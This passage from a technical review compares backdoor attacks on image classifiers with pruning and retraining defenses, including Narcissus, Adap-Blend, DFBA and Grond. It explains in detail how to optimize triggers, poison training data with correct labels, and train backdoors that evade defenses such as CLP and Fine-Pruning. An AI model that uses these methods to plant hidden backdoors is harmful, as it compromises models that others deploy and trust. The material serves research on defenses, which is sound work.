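The attacker first trains the surrogate on public images from a similar task that show none of the victim's classes, then briefly on images of the target class, here birds. The attacker starts with a blank trigger and adjusts it in a thousand small steps to lower the loss, keeping every pixel change within the limit. The attacker then adds the trigger to a few bird photographs, keeps their correct labels and puts them in the victim's training data. At test time, the attacker adds the trigger to photographs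 of anything else, at three times its training strength. On CIFAR-10, 25 poisoned images out of 50,000 gave a 97% attack success rate. The other clean-label attacks in the comparison reached at most 6% with as many poisoned images.

A network that recognizes birds needs neurons for bird features even without a backdoor. A trigger made of those features activates the same neurons, and training on thousands of clean bird photographs has already strengthened their connections to the "bird" output.

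Training also does little to make the network develop a separate trigger detector. The size of a training step is proportional to 1 − p_t, where p_t is the network's current probability for the target class. For a dog with a white square and the label "airplane", p_t starts near 0, so the step is close to full size. For a bird with the label "bird", p_t may already be 0.95, which makes the step twenty times smaller, and the trigger raises p_t further.

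If the backdoor and normal function share neurons, pruning those neurons affects both. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 point to the "bird" score for an image of a bird, and 1.2 points for an image of a dog with the strengthened trigger. Pruning seven of them leaves 3 points for the real bird and 3.6 for the dog with the trigger. Whichever of the ten neurons are pruned, the trigger's effect can't be removed without also removing their response to real birds.

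*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) describes the extreme case in a theoretical two-class model. A clean classifier in this model already responds to any trigger that correlates with the signal separating the classes. If the correlation has the right sign, the trigger can push ASR to 100% without any poisoned data. This isn't a backdoor under the paper's definition, since the attacker has planted nothing. Narcissus does use poisoned data, but the closer a trigger comes to this extreme, the less a defender can remove without also removing what the network normally uses to recognize the target class.

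Zeng and colleagues have indirect evidence that their trigger works this way. Fine-Pruning, including its retraining step, left ASR between 91% and 97%, and they suggest that the triggers "might activate similar neurons" to those that target-class images activate. They also tried I-BAU, a defense that repeatedly computes a trigger that fools the network and then trains the network to ignore it. One round of I-BAU removes most older backdoors of this type, but the Narcissus trigger was about as hard to remove as the features the network needs. I-BAU began to produce patterns with recognizable features of real classes before it had removed the attack, and clean accuracy fell as the network unlearned those features.

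### A trigger with inconsistent labels

Adap-Blend also resists many pruning defenses. Its trigger is an arbitrary picture, blended faintly into the image, with no special connection to the target class, so the Narcissus mechanism doesn't explain its resistance. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed the attack in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* to evade defenses that search the training data for a separate cluster of triggered images. They did this by changing labels and the trigger's strength.

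In an ordinary attack, every triggered training image has the target label. Qi and colleagues give a share c of them their true labels instead. Consider a neuron in the last layer with activation a that responds only to the trigger. Images with the target label strengthen its link to the target class, and images with their true labels weaken it. With step size η, the average change per image is

$$\eta\,\big[(1-c)(1-p_t)-c\,p_t\big]\,a=\eta\,(1-c-p_t)\,a$$

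The link stops growing when p_t reaches 1 − c, whereas in an ordinary attack it keeps growing as p_t approaches 100%. If half of the triggered images keep their true labels, the limit is 50%. A neuron that detects only the trigger can't fit these labels, because the same trigger appears with different ones. Qi and colleagues argue that the network must therefore combine the trigger with features of the image's real content.

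A backdoor that worked only half of the time would be of limited use, so the attacker puts only weakened or partial versions of the trigger in the training images and uses the full version at test time. Suppose the network scores "dog" 6 points above the target class, and a partial trigger adds about 6 points to the target class, which makes the two about equally likely. If the full trigger is twice as strong and the network responds in proportion, it adds about 12 points, and the target class leads by about 6.

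This account explains why the backdoor might depend on normal features, but it doesn't show that individual neurons serve both functions. Qi and colleagues reason about a layer's activations as a whole, which can combine trigger and content features from different neurons. *UNIT* included Adap-Blend in its neuron-level comparison and found that, among the 1% of neurons in one layer that mattered most for triggered images, activations were still clearly higher with the trigger than without it.

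### The accuracy cost of pruning

Xu and colleagues compared twelve attacks in 2025 and found that Narcissus and Adap-Blend kept the highest average attack success rate (ASR) after pruning. The table also lists the clean accuracy lost in each case, in percentage points. Its last row shows FT-SAM, which retrains the network instead of pruning it.

| Defense | Narcissus: ASR left | Narcissus: accuracy lost | Adap-Blend: ASR left | Adap-Blend: accuracy lost |
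|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 96.5% | 0.1 | 95.5% | 0.7 |
| ANP | 49.2% | 3.8 | 67.7% | 6.3 |
| CLP | 97.8% | 0.4 | 99.6% | 0.3 |
| RNP | 94.6% | 2.5 | 1.6% | 14.1 |
| Average of the four | 84.5% | 1.7 | 66.1% | 5.3 |
| FT-SAM | 24.0% | 1.8 | 22.4% | 1.5 |

The small loss of accuracy for Narcissus means that the defenses mostly left the relevant neurons alone. We would expect this if the trigger uses bird neurons, because Fine-Pruning, ANP and RNP are all designed to spare neurons needed to classify clean images, and CLP looks for channels with unusual weights, which bird neurons may not have. But the result would look much the same if Narcissus had its own neurons and the defenses missed them.

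For Adap-Blend, ASR fell only when clean accuracy also fell substantially, as one would expect if the backdoor and normal function share neurons. But the 14-point loss in clean accuracy under RNP probably exaggerates the overlap. RNP also lowered the BadNets network's clean accuracy by 9 points, while ANP removed the same backdoor almost completely with a loss of 1.5 points. So part of the loss under RNP comes from which neurons it prunes rather than from the backdoor.

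Retraining can remove much of a backdoor while preserving the network's normal function, which complicates the case for entanglement. FT-SAM cut the success rate of both attacks to below 25% while lowering accuracy by less than 2 points. Another retraining method, FST, cut Adap-Blend's success rate to 1.2% while lowering accuracy by 1.8 points. These losses are small, though Zeng and colleagues had claimed that any attempt to remove their trigger would inevitably hurt accuracy. The results are still compatible with shared neurons, because retraining can change a neuron's individual weights, weakening its response to the trigger while preserving its other uses.

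Xu and colleagues' test with the real trigger is also evidence against strong entanglement. They ran it on ten of the twelve networks, and pruning worked on all ten. Unless the two networks they left out were the ones with Narcissus and Adap-Blend, at least one of these backdoors has neurons that a defender who knew the trigger could delete.

### Limiting a neuron instead of deleting it

If a neuron does serve both functions, a defender can keep it but limit its output. Cheng, Shen and colleagues developed *UNIT* for what they call hybrid neurons. Because triggers push backdoor neurons to unusually high activations, the method gives each neuron k in layer l an upper bound β and replaces any larger activation with the bound:

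$$\hat F_k^{(l)}(x)=\min\big(F_k^{(l)}(x),\,\beta_k^{(l)}\big)$$

Suppose a neuron outputs between 0 and 3 on clean images and 10 when the trigger is present, and each unit of output adds half a point to the score for "airplane". Pruning the neuron removes the 5 points it adds when the trigger is present, but also the up to 1.5 points it adds on clean images. Capping its output at 3 leaves the clean contribution intact and reduces the trigger's contribution to 1.5 points.

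The defender needs some clean images, by default 5% of the training set, and splits them into a larger part for setting the bounds and a smaller part for checking accuracy. Each bound starts at the neuron's average activation plus four standard deviations. The defender then adjusts all the bounds together to minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\beta(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\alpha\,\|\beta\|_1$$

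The first term is the error of the bounded network f_β on clean images. The second is the total size of the bounds, which the defender wants to make small. After each of about 50 steps, the defender measures accuracy on held-out images. If accuracy has dropped by more than 2 percentage points, the defender halves α so that the next steps restore it. Otherwise the defender doubles α, which tightens the bounds. The final network uses the tightest bounds that kept the drop in accuracy within 2 points.

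The bounds have to differ between neurons. Cheng and colleagues also tried one rule for all neurons against DFST, an attack whose trigger changes the style of the whole image. Bounds at 3.5 standard deviations above each neuron's mean kept clean accuracy at 90% but left the attack success rate (ASR) at 20%. Bounds at 1.5 standard deviations cut ASR to 4% but also cut accuracy to 40%. Bounds fitted to each neuron individually also cut ASR to 4% but kept accuracy at 92%.

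Across fourteen attacks on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, UNIT cut the average ASR from 98% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 94.3% to 91.8%. ANP left an average ASR of 27% in the same test. ANP had the least effect on Adap-Blend and on Reflection, which blends a second image into the photograph like a reflection in glass. It left an ASR of 70% on Adap-Blend and 93% on Reflection, compared with 15% and 7% for UNIT. On a vision transformer with a BadNets backdoor, bounds on the attention layers cut ASR from 100% to 6% and lowered accuracy by 3 points.

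UNIT did less well against two recent clean-label attacks, Narcissus and COMBAT. Cheng and colleagues report that it left Narcissus with an ASR of 38% and COMBAT with 49%, and reduced accuracy by about 4 points in both cases. They suggest that these triggers change the activations too subtly for the bounds to catch. For Narcissus, this fits the mechanism above, because a trigger made of bird features may need activations only slightly higher than those of real birds.

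Adap-Blend seems to lie between Narcissus and the older attacks. When the defender had 1% of the training data instead of 5%, UNIT left Adap-Blend's attack success rate at 48%, compared with 12% or less for every other attack in that test. The trigger's activations are probably close enough to the clean range that rough bounds let many of them through.

UNIT's success shows that a backdoor can share neurons with normal function and still be removable, because the two can use the same neuron at different levels of activation. Cheng and colleagues tested this with backdoors that work only on one class of images, which forces the network to combine the trigger with ordinary class features. UNIT cut the attack success rate from about 98% to between 0% and 4.4%. Adding a training loss that pulled clean and triggered activations together didn't help the attacker, at least with a BadNets trigger.

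But UNIT's success doesn't prove that hybrid neurons are common. UNIT bounds every neuron's activation, so it also limits neurons that serve only the backdoor, without identifying them. It could therefore beat pruning simply because pruning picks the wrong neurons.

### Measuring the overlap

Cheng and colleagues report a more direct sign that the two functions share neurons. When they used RNP to prune more and more neurons from the network with the Reflection backdoor, clean accuracy and ASR fell at a similar rate, so no stopping point gave a network that was both accurate and safe. They conclude that some neurons handle both tasks. However, the same curves would appear if separate neurons handled each task and RNP pruned the two kinds in a mixed order. Repeating the experiment with the neurons ranked using the real trigger would help distinguish the two explanations.

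*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) adds the trigger to images from other classes and compares their activations with those of clean target-class images. It uses a version of cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of activations in the same proportions and 0 for two with nothing in common. Triggered images resembled target-class images less than target-class images resembled each other. For most attacks, except IAD and Bpp, the similarity between triggered and target-class images was also lower in deep layers than in early ones.

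This suggests that the typical trigger, unlike Narcissus's, does not imitate the target class. But the backdoor and normal function could still share neurons. If two neurons output 9 and 1 on a triggered image and 1 and 9 on a bird, the cosine similarity is only 0.22, although both neurons are active on both images. The comparison also covers only the target class, and a backdoor neuron might help recognize a different class.

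A direct test would use the real trigger to choose neurons, remove them singly and in groups, and record both ASR and the accuracy for each class. If the Narcissus mechanism is right, removals that stop the attack should reduce accuracy on birds more than on trucks or ships. Zeng and colleagues tracked accuracy on birds during Fine-Pruning, and it fell from 93.4% to between 92.2% and 93.0%, depending on the settings. But ASR never fell below 90%, so the defense had not removed enough of the backdoor to test the prediction.

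## The case that the attacker decides how far the backdoor spreads

A supply-chain attacker, who trains the network or edits its finished weights, can choose which neurons carry the backdoor, while a poisoning attacker has to accept whatever training produces. Some researchers therefore think backdoors end up concentrated in a few neurons because of ordinary training, not because backdoors have to be. They argue that studies keep finding a few prominent backdoor neurons because the attackers in those studies did nothing to avoid them. Tan and Shokri (2019) made an early version of this argument in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, where they criticized existing defenses for assuming that the attacker doesn't know about them.

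A single layer is enough to show how much freedom such an attacker has. Suppose the attack needs to add 10 points to the target class's score. The training loss depends only on the total, so two neurons with 5 points each and a hundred neurons with 0.1 points each give the same loss. An attacker who controls training can favor one arrangement by adding a penalty R on the network's internals:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta)$$

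L is the error on clean and triggered images, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If R is the sum of the squared contributions, it equals 5² + 5² = 50 for the two neurons and 100 × 0.1² = 1 for the hundred. For a fixed total contribution, R is smallest when all neurons contribute equally, so the penalty pushes training toward an even spread. The published attacks use other penalties or edit the weights directly, but they also rely on the attacker's freedom to choose how the backdoor is spread across neurons.

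### Backdoors written into the weights

The attacker can also make a backdoor as narrow as possible. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) did this in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* with an attack called subnet replacement. Their attacker knows the network's architecture but not the values of its weights, and can overwrite some of those weights while the network is already in use.

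The attacker trains a separate, very thin network g, usually one channel wide, that only detects the trigger:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[g(x;w)^2+\lambda\,\big(g(\delta(x);w)-a\big)^2\Big]$$

Here δ(x) is the image with the trigger, and a is a large number, such as 20. The first term keeps the output near zero on clean images, and the second pushes it toward a when the trigger is present. This detector replaces one channel in each layer of the victim's network. It exchanges no signals with the other channels, and its output feeds only into the score of the target class.

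On VGG-16, a wide convolutional network, the detector took up less than 0.05% of the network's capacity. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 100%, and clean accuracy fell by a median of 0.24 percentage points. On MobileNet-V2, a compact network, clean accuracy fell by a median of 9.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.6 on ImageNet. The backdoor does nothing on clean images, so the drop comes from the channels that the attacker overwrote, and a compact network has fewer to spare.

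This backdoor is extremely localized. It shares no neurons with normal function, and its channels form a chain, so removing any one of them would break it. Yet Qi and colleagues report that, to their surprise, it resisted Fine-Pruning, even though its trigger detector barely activates on clean images, which is the sign Fine-Pruning relies on. A backdoor can therefore be highly concentrated and still survive a defense designed to find that kind of backdoor.

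Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) published an attack called handcrafted backdoors, in which the attacker also sets weights directly. According to Cao, Jia and colleagues in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024), that attacker needs clean samples from the training data's distribution to decide which weights to change. Their own attack, DFBA, needs no data or retraining.

DFBA uses a single neuron in each layer before the output. The neuron in the first layer responds only to the part of the image where the trigger goes, and its weights keep it inactive unless the trigger's pattern is there. The neurons in the middle layers amplify its signal, and the neuron in the last of these layers raises the score of the target class and lowers the scores of all the others. Cao and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate with less than 3% loss of clean accuracy, and claim that, under mild assumptions,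 several leading defenses provably cannot detect or remove the backdoor.

Results were more mixed in the 2025 comparison by Xu and colleagues. All four pruning defenses disabled DFBA, leaving an average attack success rate (ASR) of 5%. Three of them, ANP, CLP and RNP, barely reduced clean accuracy, from 88.99% to 88.96%. The five defenses that retrain the network did much worse on average. I-BAU and BTI-DBF(U) left ASR at 100%, and FST left it at 58%. The other two, plain retraining on clean images and FT-SAM, worked well, leaving ASR at 10% and 5%.

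The way training changes weights can explain why retraining often fails. Let w be a weight leading into a neuron, v a weight leading out of it, z the neuron's weighted sum and a its output. One clean image changes these weights in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial a}\,\phi'(z)\,a_{\text{prev}},\qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial v}=\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z_{\text{next}}}\,a$$

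where a_prev is the activation that w carries and z_next is the sum that v feeds. If a ReLU neuron is silent, its slope φ′(z) and its output a are both zero, so both expressions are zero. Clean images that never activate the switch therefore leave the whole path as it was. I-BAU and BTI-DBF(U) first search for a trigger and then train the network to ignore what they found. This search probably runs into the same problem, because a silent switch gives no hint about which change to the image would activate it.

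Plain retraining may have succeeded because some clean images did activate the path, or because of weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, including those of silent neurons. Pruning doesn't depend on gradients, so being silent doesn't protect the neuron from it.

This also partly reconciles the two papers. The formal claim of Cao and colleagues covers detection methods and fine-tuning. Their claim that DFBA survives pruning is based on experiments, and the 2025 results contradict it. However, the two implementations may not be equivalent. The DFBA network in the 2025 test had a clean accuracy of 89%, almost 6 points below that study's benign network. This loss is about twice what Cao and colleagues report.

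### Attacks that anticipate pruning

*Fine-Pruning*, the paper by Liu and colleagues that proposed pruning as a defense, also describes the oldest attack designed to survive it. The attacker knows that the defender will remove the least active neurons, so the attacker removes the idle neurons first, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones and then puts the idle neurons back as decoys. The defender then prunes the decoys, and the backdoor remains in neurons that are also active on clean images.

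Liu and colleagues answered this attack by adding a second step to their method, retraining the pruned network on clean images. The gradient formulas support this step, since they show that retraining changes neurons that are active on clean images. The attacker seems to face a trade-off, because a backdoor that uses only neurons silent on clean images, such as DFBA's, can survive retraining but is easy to prune, and routing it through active neurons makes it hard to prune but lets retraining alter it.

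Tan and Shokri trained backdoors against a stronger pruning rule from Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defense. The rule ranks the neurons in a layer by how much their average activation differs between clean and triggered images, a measure close to TAC, and prunes the highest-ranked first. Neural Cleanse has to reconstruct the trigger first, but Tan and Shokri gave the defender the real one, a white square in the corner of the image.

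In the targeted version of the attack, the attacker runs this defense on an ordinary backdoored network to find the backdoor neurons, then retrains the network with a penalty that shrinks those neurons' activations to a hundred-thousandth or a millionth of their size. The other neurons' activations stay the same size. Larger weights later in the network can make up for the difference. For example, if a neuron's activation rises by 10 when the trigger appears, a weight of 0.5 turns this into 5 points for the target class. If the rise shrinks to 0.0001, a weight of 50,000 still produces 5 points.

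On DenseNet, a convolutional network trained on the GTSRB dataset of German traffic signs, the defense removed the ordinary backdoor but lowered accuracy by about 8%. Against the targeted version, it pruned clean neurons first. Accuracy fell sharply, and the attack success rate rose because fewer clean neurons remained to counteract the trigger.

The same neurons carry the backdoor as before, but with much smaller signals, so this result is not evidence that the backdoor has spread. The attack defeats measurements of how strongly each neuron responds, but a defender could still find the backdoor neurons by measuring each neuron's influence on the output.

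The general version of the attack doesn't target any one defense. The attacker trains a second network D, the discriminator, to tell from a layer's activations H(x) whether an image contains the trigger. The classifier f learns to give the right answers and to mislead the discriminator:

$$\min_\theta\;\ell\big(f(x),y\big)-\lambda\,\ell_D\big(D(H(x)),B(x)\big)$$

B(x) is 1 for triggered images and 0 for clean ones, and ℓ_D is the discriminator's error, which the discriminator is trained to minimize. Ideally for the attacker, clean and triggered images produce the same distribution of activations.

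The attacker can't fully reach that ideal. If the two distributions were identical, the later layers would assign the target class to the same share of clean and triggered images, and the attack would fail. At best, the attacker can make triggered images produce the activations of clean images from the target class. Neurons that recognize the target class then also carry the backdoor. By using the penalty, the attacker would therefore deliberately create the kind of overlap that a Narcissus trigger gets by resembling the target class.

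On a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, pruning removed the ordinary backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. When the attacker trained with the discriminator's penalty, pruning removed the backdoor completely only when accuracy had fallen to 20%, not far above the 10% of random guessing. Training the backdoor to resist pruning this well took 1,000 passes through the training data, while 30 were enough to evade two defenses that search the training set for poisoned images.

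Tan and Shokri tried pruning on four combinations of network and dataset, and in two of them it failed even against the ordinary backdoor. Accuracy dropped below 40% before the attack stopped working. They left these two out of the pruning comparison. But the attacker had done nothing to hide the backdoor and the defender had the real trigger, so ordinary training apparently doesn't always produce a backdoor that this kind of pruning can isolate. The defender pruned only one hidden layer and ranked neurons by response rather than influence, which weakens this evidence.

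DFST, whose trigger changes the style of the whole image, uses another approach, called controlled detoxification. During training, the attacker repeatedly looks for neurons that the backdoor has compromised and retrains the network so that it can't rely on them. According to Xu and colleagues, this keeps the network from picking up simple features of the trigger.

Detoxification did not make DFST hard to prune in the comparison. Of the four pruning defenses, only Fine-Pruning failed. The attack success rate (ASR) was 4% after CLP, 13% after RNP, and 2% after plain retraining on clean images. SSDT, another supply-chain attack, adds terms to the loss that blur the difference between normal and triggered images. Pruning left it with an average ASR of 1.5%. An attacker who controls training can spread a backdoor, but these two attacks did not do so effectively.

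### Entanglement as a training penalty

Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, wrote the overlap with normal function directly into the training objective. Their trigger is almost invisible. It changes about 1% of the pixel values in a traffic sign and 2% in a photograph of a face, each by one step out of 255. The penalty compares a layer's activations on a triggered image with the average activations on clean images from the target class:

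$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{etg}}=\big(\bar h_t-h(\delta(x))\big)^2$$

Here h is the list of activations and h̄_t is their average for the target class t. The penalty specifies the desired activations directly, so the attacker doesn't need a discriminator. The attacker adds the penalty to the usual classification loss with a weight of 0.3.

Zhong and colleagues trained backdoored ResNet-18 models on traffic signs and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that they sorted into eight categories. The attack success rate (ASR) was above 99% on both, and clean accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than without a backdoor. When they pruned neurons that were dormant on clean images, ASR and clean accuracy fell together, which did not happen with two older attacks.

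They then trained a network without the penalty, and the backdoor could be pruned again. On the face photographs, cutting 504 neurons reduced ASR to 23%, while clean accuracy fell by only about 3%. The attacker's training objective therefore determined whether pruning worked. Dropping the penalty may have changed the trigger as well as the classifier, because a second network generates the trigger for each image and learns from the same objective.

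But the number 504 does not support the few-neurons view, because the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet-18 has only 512 channels. The defender removed about 98% of the layer, and the network kept nearly all of its clean accuracy with the remaining eight channels. The experiment shows that the backdoor without the penalty was separable from normal function, but it provides almost no evidence about how many neurons carried it. As far as this evidence goes, the penalty entangled the backdoor with normal function rather than spreading it over more neurons.

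### Grond

Grond is the most thoroughly tested attack of this type. Xu and colleagues built it after finding prominent neurons in networks backdoored by existing attacks. They ran a pruning defense during training so that the network would have to learn a backdoor the defense can't find. They compare this to adversarial training, in which a network becomes more robust to manipulated images by training on them.

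The first of the attack's two parts is the trigger, a faint pattern that changes no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255. The attacker optimizes it on a surrogate network so that adding it to any image pushes the network's prediction toward the target class, "bird". As in Narcissus, the trigger therefore contains features of the target class, and the attacker adds it only to training images of birds, leaving their labels unchanged.

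The other part, adversarial backdoor injection or ABI, acts on the weights. After each pass through the training data, the attacker computes for every channel the bound on its sensitivity that CLP uses to find backdoor channels. If a channel's bound is unusually high for its layer, the channel receives the average weights of the layer:

$$\theta_l^{(k)}:=\begin{cases}\operatorname{mean}(\theta_l), & \sigma(\theta_l^{(k)})>\operatorname{mean}(\sigma(\theta_l))+u\cdot\operatorname{std}(\sigma(\theta_l))\\[2pt]\theta_l^{(k)}, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

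Here θ with indices l and k stands for the weights of channel k in layer l, σ is the bound, and u is a constant set to 3. CLP would set such a channel to zero. Xu and colleagues found that training did not converge when they did this, so they use the average instead.

The rule favors spreading the backdoor. Suppose a layer has 100 channels, where 99 have a bound of 1 and the one that detects the trigger has a bound of 5. The mean is 1.04 and the standard deviation is about 0.4, so the limit is about 2.2 and the rule zeroes the detector's weights. Now suppose 20 channels detect the trigger together, with a bound of 1.2 each. The mean is still 1.04, but the standard deviation is only 0.08, so the limit is 1.28 and no channel exceeds it.

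Training continues after every such correction, for 200 passes on CIFAR-10. A single strong detector may form again, but the next correction will remove it. A backdoor spread over many channels that each contribute a little survives from one pass to the next and can keep improving. Xu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor ends up in neurons throughout the network.

Their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 appear below for three shares of poisoned training data. All values are percentages.

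| Defense | ASR, 5% poisoned | Clean accuracy | ASR, 1% poisoned | Clean accuracy | ASR, 0.5% poisoned | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 93.4 | 93.5 | 94.3 | 92.9 | 94.4 |
| Fine-Pruning | 99.7 | 93.1 | 96.3 | 93.3 | 91.0 | 93.3 |
| ANP | 94.0 | 91.4 | 91.5 | 92.9 | 84.0 | 93.9 |
| CLP | 87.9 | 93.3 | 87.6 | 94.3 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| RNP | 85.2 | 91.8 | 94.9 | 92.1 | 84.6 | 92.0 |
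| Average of the four | 91.7 | 92.4 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 93.4 |

The backdoor lowers clean accuracy only slightly from the 94.8% that the benign network reached in the same study. Grond's survival against CLP is unsurprising, because the attacker trained the network against the measure CLP uses. Its resistance to ANP and RNP is more informative, because those methods use other signs to identify backdoor neurons.

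Grond also survives both pruning and retraining, despite an apparent trade-off between the two. The table compares the four supply-chain attacks in the study, with Grond at 5% poisoned data.

| Attack | What the attacker does to the network | Average ASR after four pruning defenses | Average ASR after five retraining defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFBA | Writes a path of single neurons | 5% | 55% |
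| DFST | Retrains compromised neurons | 28% | 9% |
| SSDT | Blurs differences in activations | 1% | 1% |
| Grond | Resets prominent channels during training | 92% | 93% |

These averages are not direct evidence that the backdoor is spread out, because a defense can also fail by picking the wrong neurons. TAC gives better evidence because it is measured with the real trigger. Xu and colleagues computed it for the 512 channels in the last block of ResNet-18. In networks backdoored by the older attacks, a few channels had far higher values than the rest. With Grond, the values were much more even, and hardly any channels stood out.

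They then pruned the channels with the highest TAC. For each of ten older attacks, some threshold removed the backdoor while keeping the network accurate. For Grond, pruning by TAC lowered clean accuracy, and they found no threshold that did both. The flat curve suggests that the backdoor is less concentrated, and the loss of accuracy suggests that it is entangled with the network's normal function. Even a defender who had the trigger could not have repaired this network by using TAC to prune that layer. Pruning a different set of channels might still work, because TAC measures how strongly a channel responds to the trigger, not how much it influences the output.

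### What the trigger and the training each contribute

Grond combines a special trigger with a special training procedure, ABI, and its resistance could come from either. When Xu and colleagues removed ABI and kept the trigger, CLP or FT-SAM could stop the attack on ResNet-18. They therefore call ABI the key component.

Other results in the paper show that ABI alone protects a backdoor against CLP but not necessarily against retraining. AdvDoor, an older attack, uses the same trigger and target class as Grond but relabels its poisoned images and doesn't use ABI. CLP cut its attack success rate to 6%. Xu and colleagues also tried a version of Grond with relabeled images, which is close to AdvDoor plus ABI. With 5% poisoned data, this version's success rate was still 100% after CLP. Retraining with FT-SAM reduced both attacks' success rates to about 1% or less.

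Xu and colleagues also tested ABI with an ordinary trigger. They shrank a photograph of a car to eight by eight pixels, pasted it onto images from other classes and relabeled those images as airplanes. Although the trigger has nothing to do with airplanes, the attack still worked on every triggered image after pruning with CLP. After fine-tuning with FT-SAM, it worked on only 7%. To survive FT-SAM on this network, the backdoor seems to need ABI, a trigger made of the target class's features, and correctly labeled images.

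Adding ABI to the older attacks raised all of their success rates after pruning with ANP, most clearly for BadNets, Blend, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend. This strongly supports the view that the attacker decides how far the backdoor spreads, because only the training changed, not the triggers.

ABI helped only a little for WaNet, IAD and Bpp, whose triggers are hard to see. This fits Xu and colleagues' suspicion that a faint trigger needs a few influential features. If they are right, the attacker can't freely decide how far the backdoor spreads, because the choice of trigger partly determines it. Grond's trigger is also faint, but it consists of bird features, so the network already responds to it without a special detector.

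### How much control the attacker needs

One objection to this case is that only a supply-chain attacker can reset weights during training. Xu and colleagues tested whether poisoned data could replace ABI. They put the trigger on many bird images, as before, and on a small number of correctly labeled images from every other class, to weaken the link between the trigger and "bird". With very few of these extra images, the trigger worked 91% of the time, but CLP reduced this to 6%. With many, the network hardly learned the backdoor.

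This was a single method, so it doesn't prove that poisoning can't spread a backdoor. Narcissus and Adap-Blend, which only poison data, also resisted most of the pruning defenses in the same study. Still, no poisoning attack in the comparison did as well as Grond across all nine pruning and retraining defenses. The few-neurons assumption remains more plausible when the victim trained the network on data from an untrusted source.

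The reply is less reassuring for victims who adopt a finished model, the group that relies most on pruning. A model from a careless but honest supplier may contain an ordinary, prunable backdoor that came in with the data. If the supplier is the attacker, nothing stops it from using ABI. The victim can't easily tell the two situations apart. In tests on twenty Grond networks at each of the three poisoning rates, none of five detection methods flagged more than five of the twenty as backdoored.

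A defender can also adapt to the attack. TAC pruning was the strongest such test, because it uses the trigger. Xu and colleagues also added random noise to the weights and biases of the batch normalization layers, which ABI does not control directly. With noise of up to 40%, Grond's clean accuracy fell from 94% to 88%, but its attack success rate stayed at 99%. This is weak evidence about spreading, because they did not report how an ordinary backdoor responds to the same noise. ANP is a harder test because it searches for the most damaging perturbation instead of using a random one.

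Because Grond's trigger is an adversarial perturbation, Xu and colleagues tested another adaptive defense, training the networks to resist such perturbations. On ResNet-18, this raised accuracy under a standard adversarial attack from 4% to 62%, but it reduced Grond's success rate only from 98% to 90% and lowered clean accuracy by 5 points. On DenseNet121, the success rate fell from 81% to 64%.

FT-SAM weakens Grond more than the other defenses do. On ResNet-18, it left an ASR of between 77% and 80%, the lowest of the nine defenses at each of the three poisoning rates. FT-SAM retrains the network, which can adjust every neuron slightly, so it doesn't depend on the backdoor being confined to a few. Xu and colleagues say Grond resists FT-SAM because ABI has already reduced the large weights that FT-SAM targets.

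The backdoor's resistance to FT-SAM varies greatly between networks. On DenseNet121, FT-SAM cut the attack success rate to 24% when the attacker had computed the trigger on a ResNet-18, and to 17% when the trigger came from a DenseNet121. Clean accuracy fell by less than 1.5 points in both cases. On a small InceptionNeXt, the attack success rate after FT-SAM was 2% with a ResNet-18 trigger but 90% with a trigger computed on the same InceptionNeXt architecture. A supply-chain attacker knows which architecture the victim will receive and can choose the better trigger, but on DenseNet121 neither trigger protected the backdoor.

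The version of Grond with relabeled images was even less predictable. FT-SAM removed the backdoor completely when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, but left its success rate at 99% when the attacker had poisoned 0.5%. An attacker can test finished networks against known defenses and hand over only one whose backdoor survives, while the defender has only that network to work with.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor is easier to hide in a larger model. On ResNet101, a 101-layer network, Grond's ASR was still 99% after FT-SAM. They also adapted ABI to four vision transformers by treating each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, as a neuron. They halved a prominent head's weights instead of replacing them. Three retraining defenses, including FT-SAM, left ASR above 85% in every case.

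The transformer results are hard to compare with the others because the trigger was twice as strong and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 79% to 83% before any defense. The experiment also didn't include a pruning defense or measure how the backdoor was distributed over the heads. It shows that these backdoors survive retraining, but not that ABI spread them.

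## The case that the backdoor is a direction, not a set of neurons

Xu and colleagues treated attention heads as neurons when they planted Grond in vision transformers. Some researchers think a backdoor is instead a direction in activation space, and that a defender should remove that direction and leave the neurons in place.

### More features than neurons

This view starts from the idea that a layer can store more features than it has neurons. A feature is anything the network keeps track of, such as a vertical edge, a floppy ear or a trigger. Two neurons can hold three features if each feature is a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

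$$f_1=(1,\;0),\qquad f_2=(-0.5,\;0.87),\qquad f_3=(-0.5,\;-0.87)$$

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the products. If only f₂ is present, at strength 1, the reading is 1 for f₂ and −0.5 for each of the others, and a ReLU turns the negative readings into zero. When two features appear together, the reading for each of them is only 0.5, so the arrangement works best for features that rarely occur.

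Researchers call this superposition. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, small networks built to study it stored more features in superposition as the features became rarer. A trigger is also rare, even in a poisoned training set.

Suppose the trigger is f₂. Pruning the first neuron leaves the trigger at 0.75 of its strength and erases f₁ completely. Pruning the second leaves the trigger at 0.25 and makes it indistinguishable from f₃. Projection instead subtracts the part of the activations that lies along f₂. This reduces the trigger to zero, while f₁ and f₃ keep 0.75 of their strength and remain easy to tell apart.

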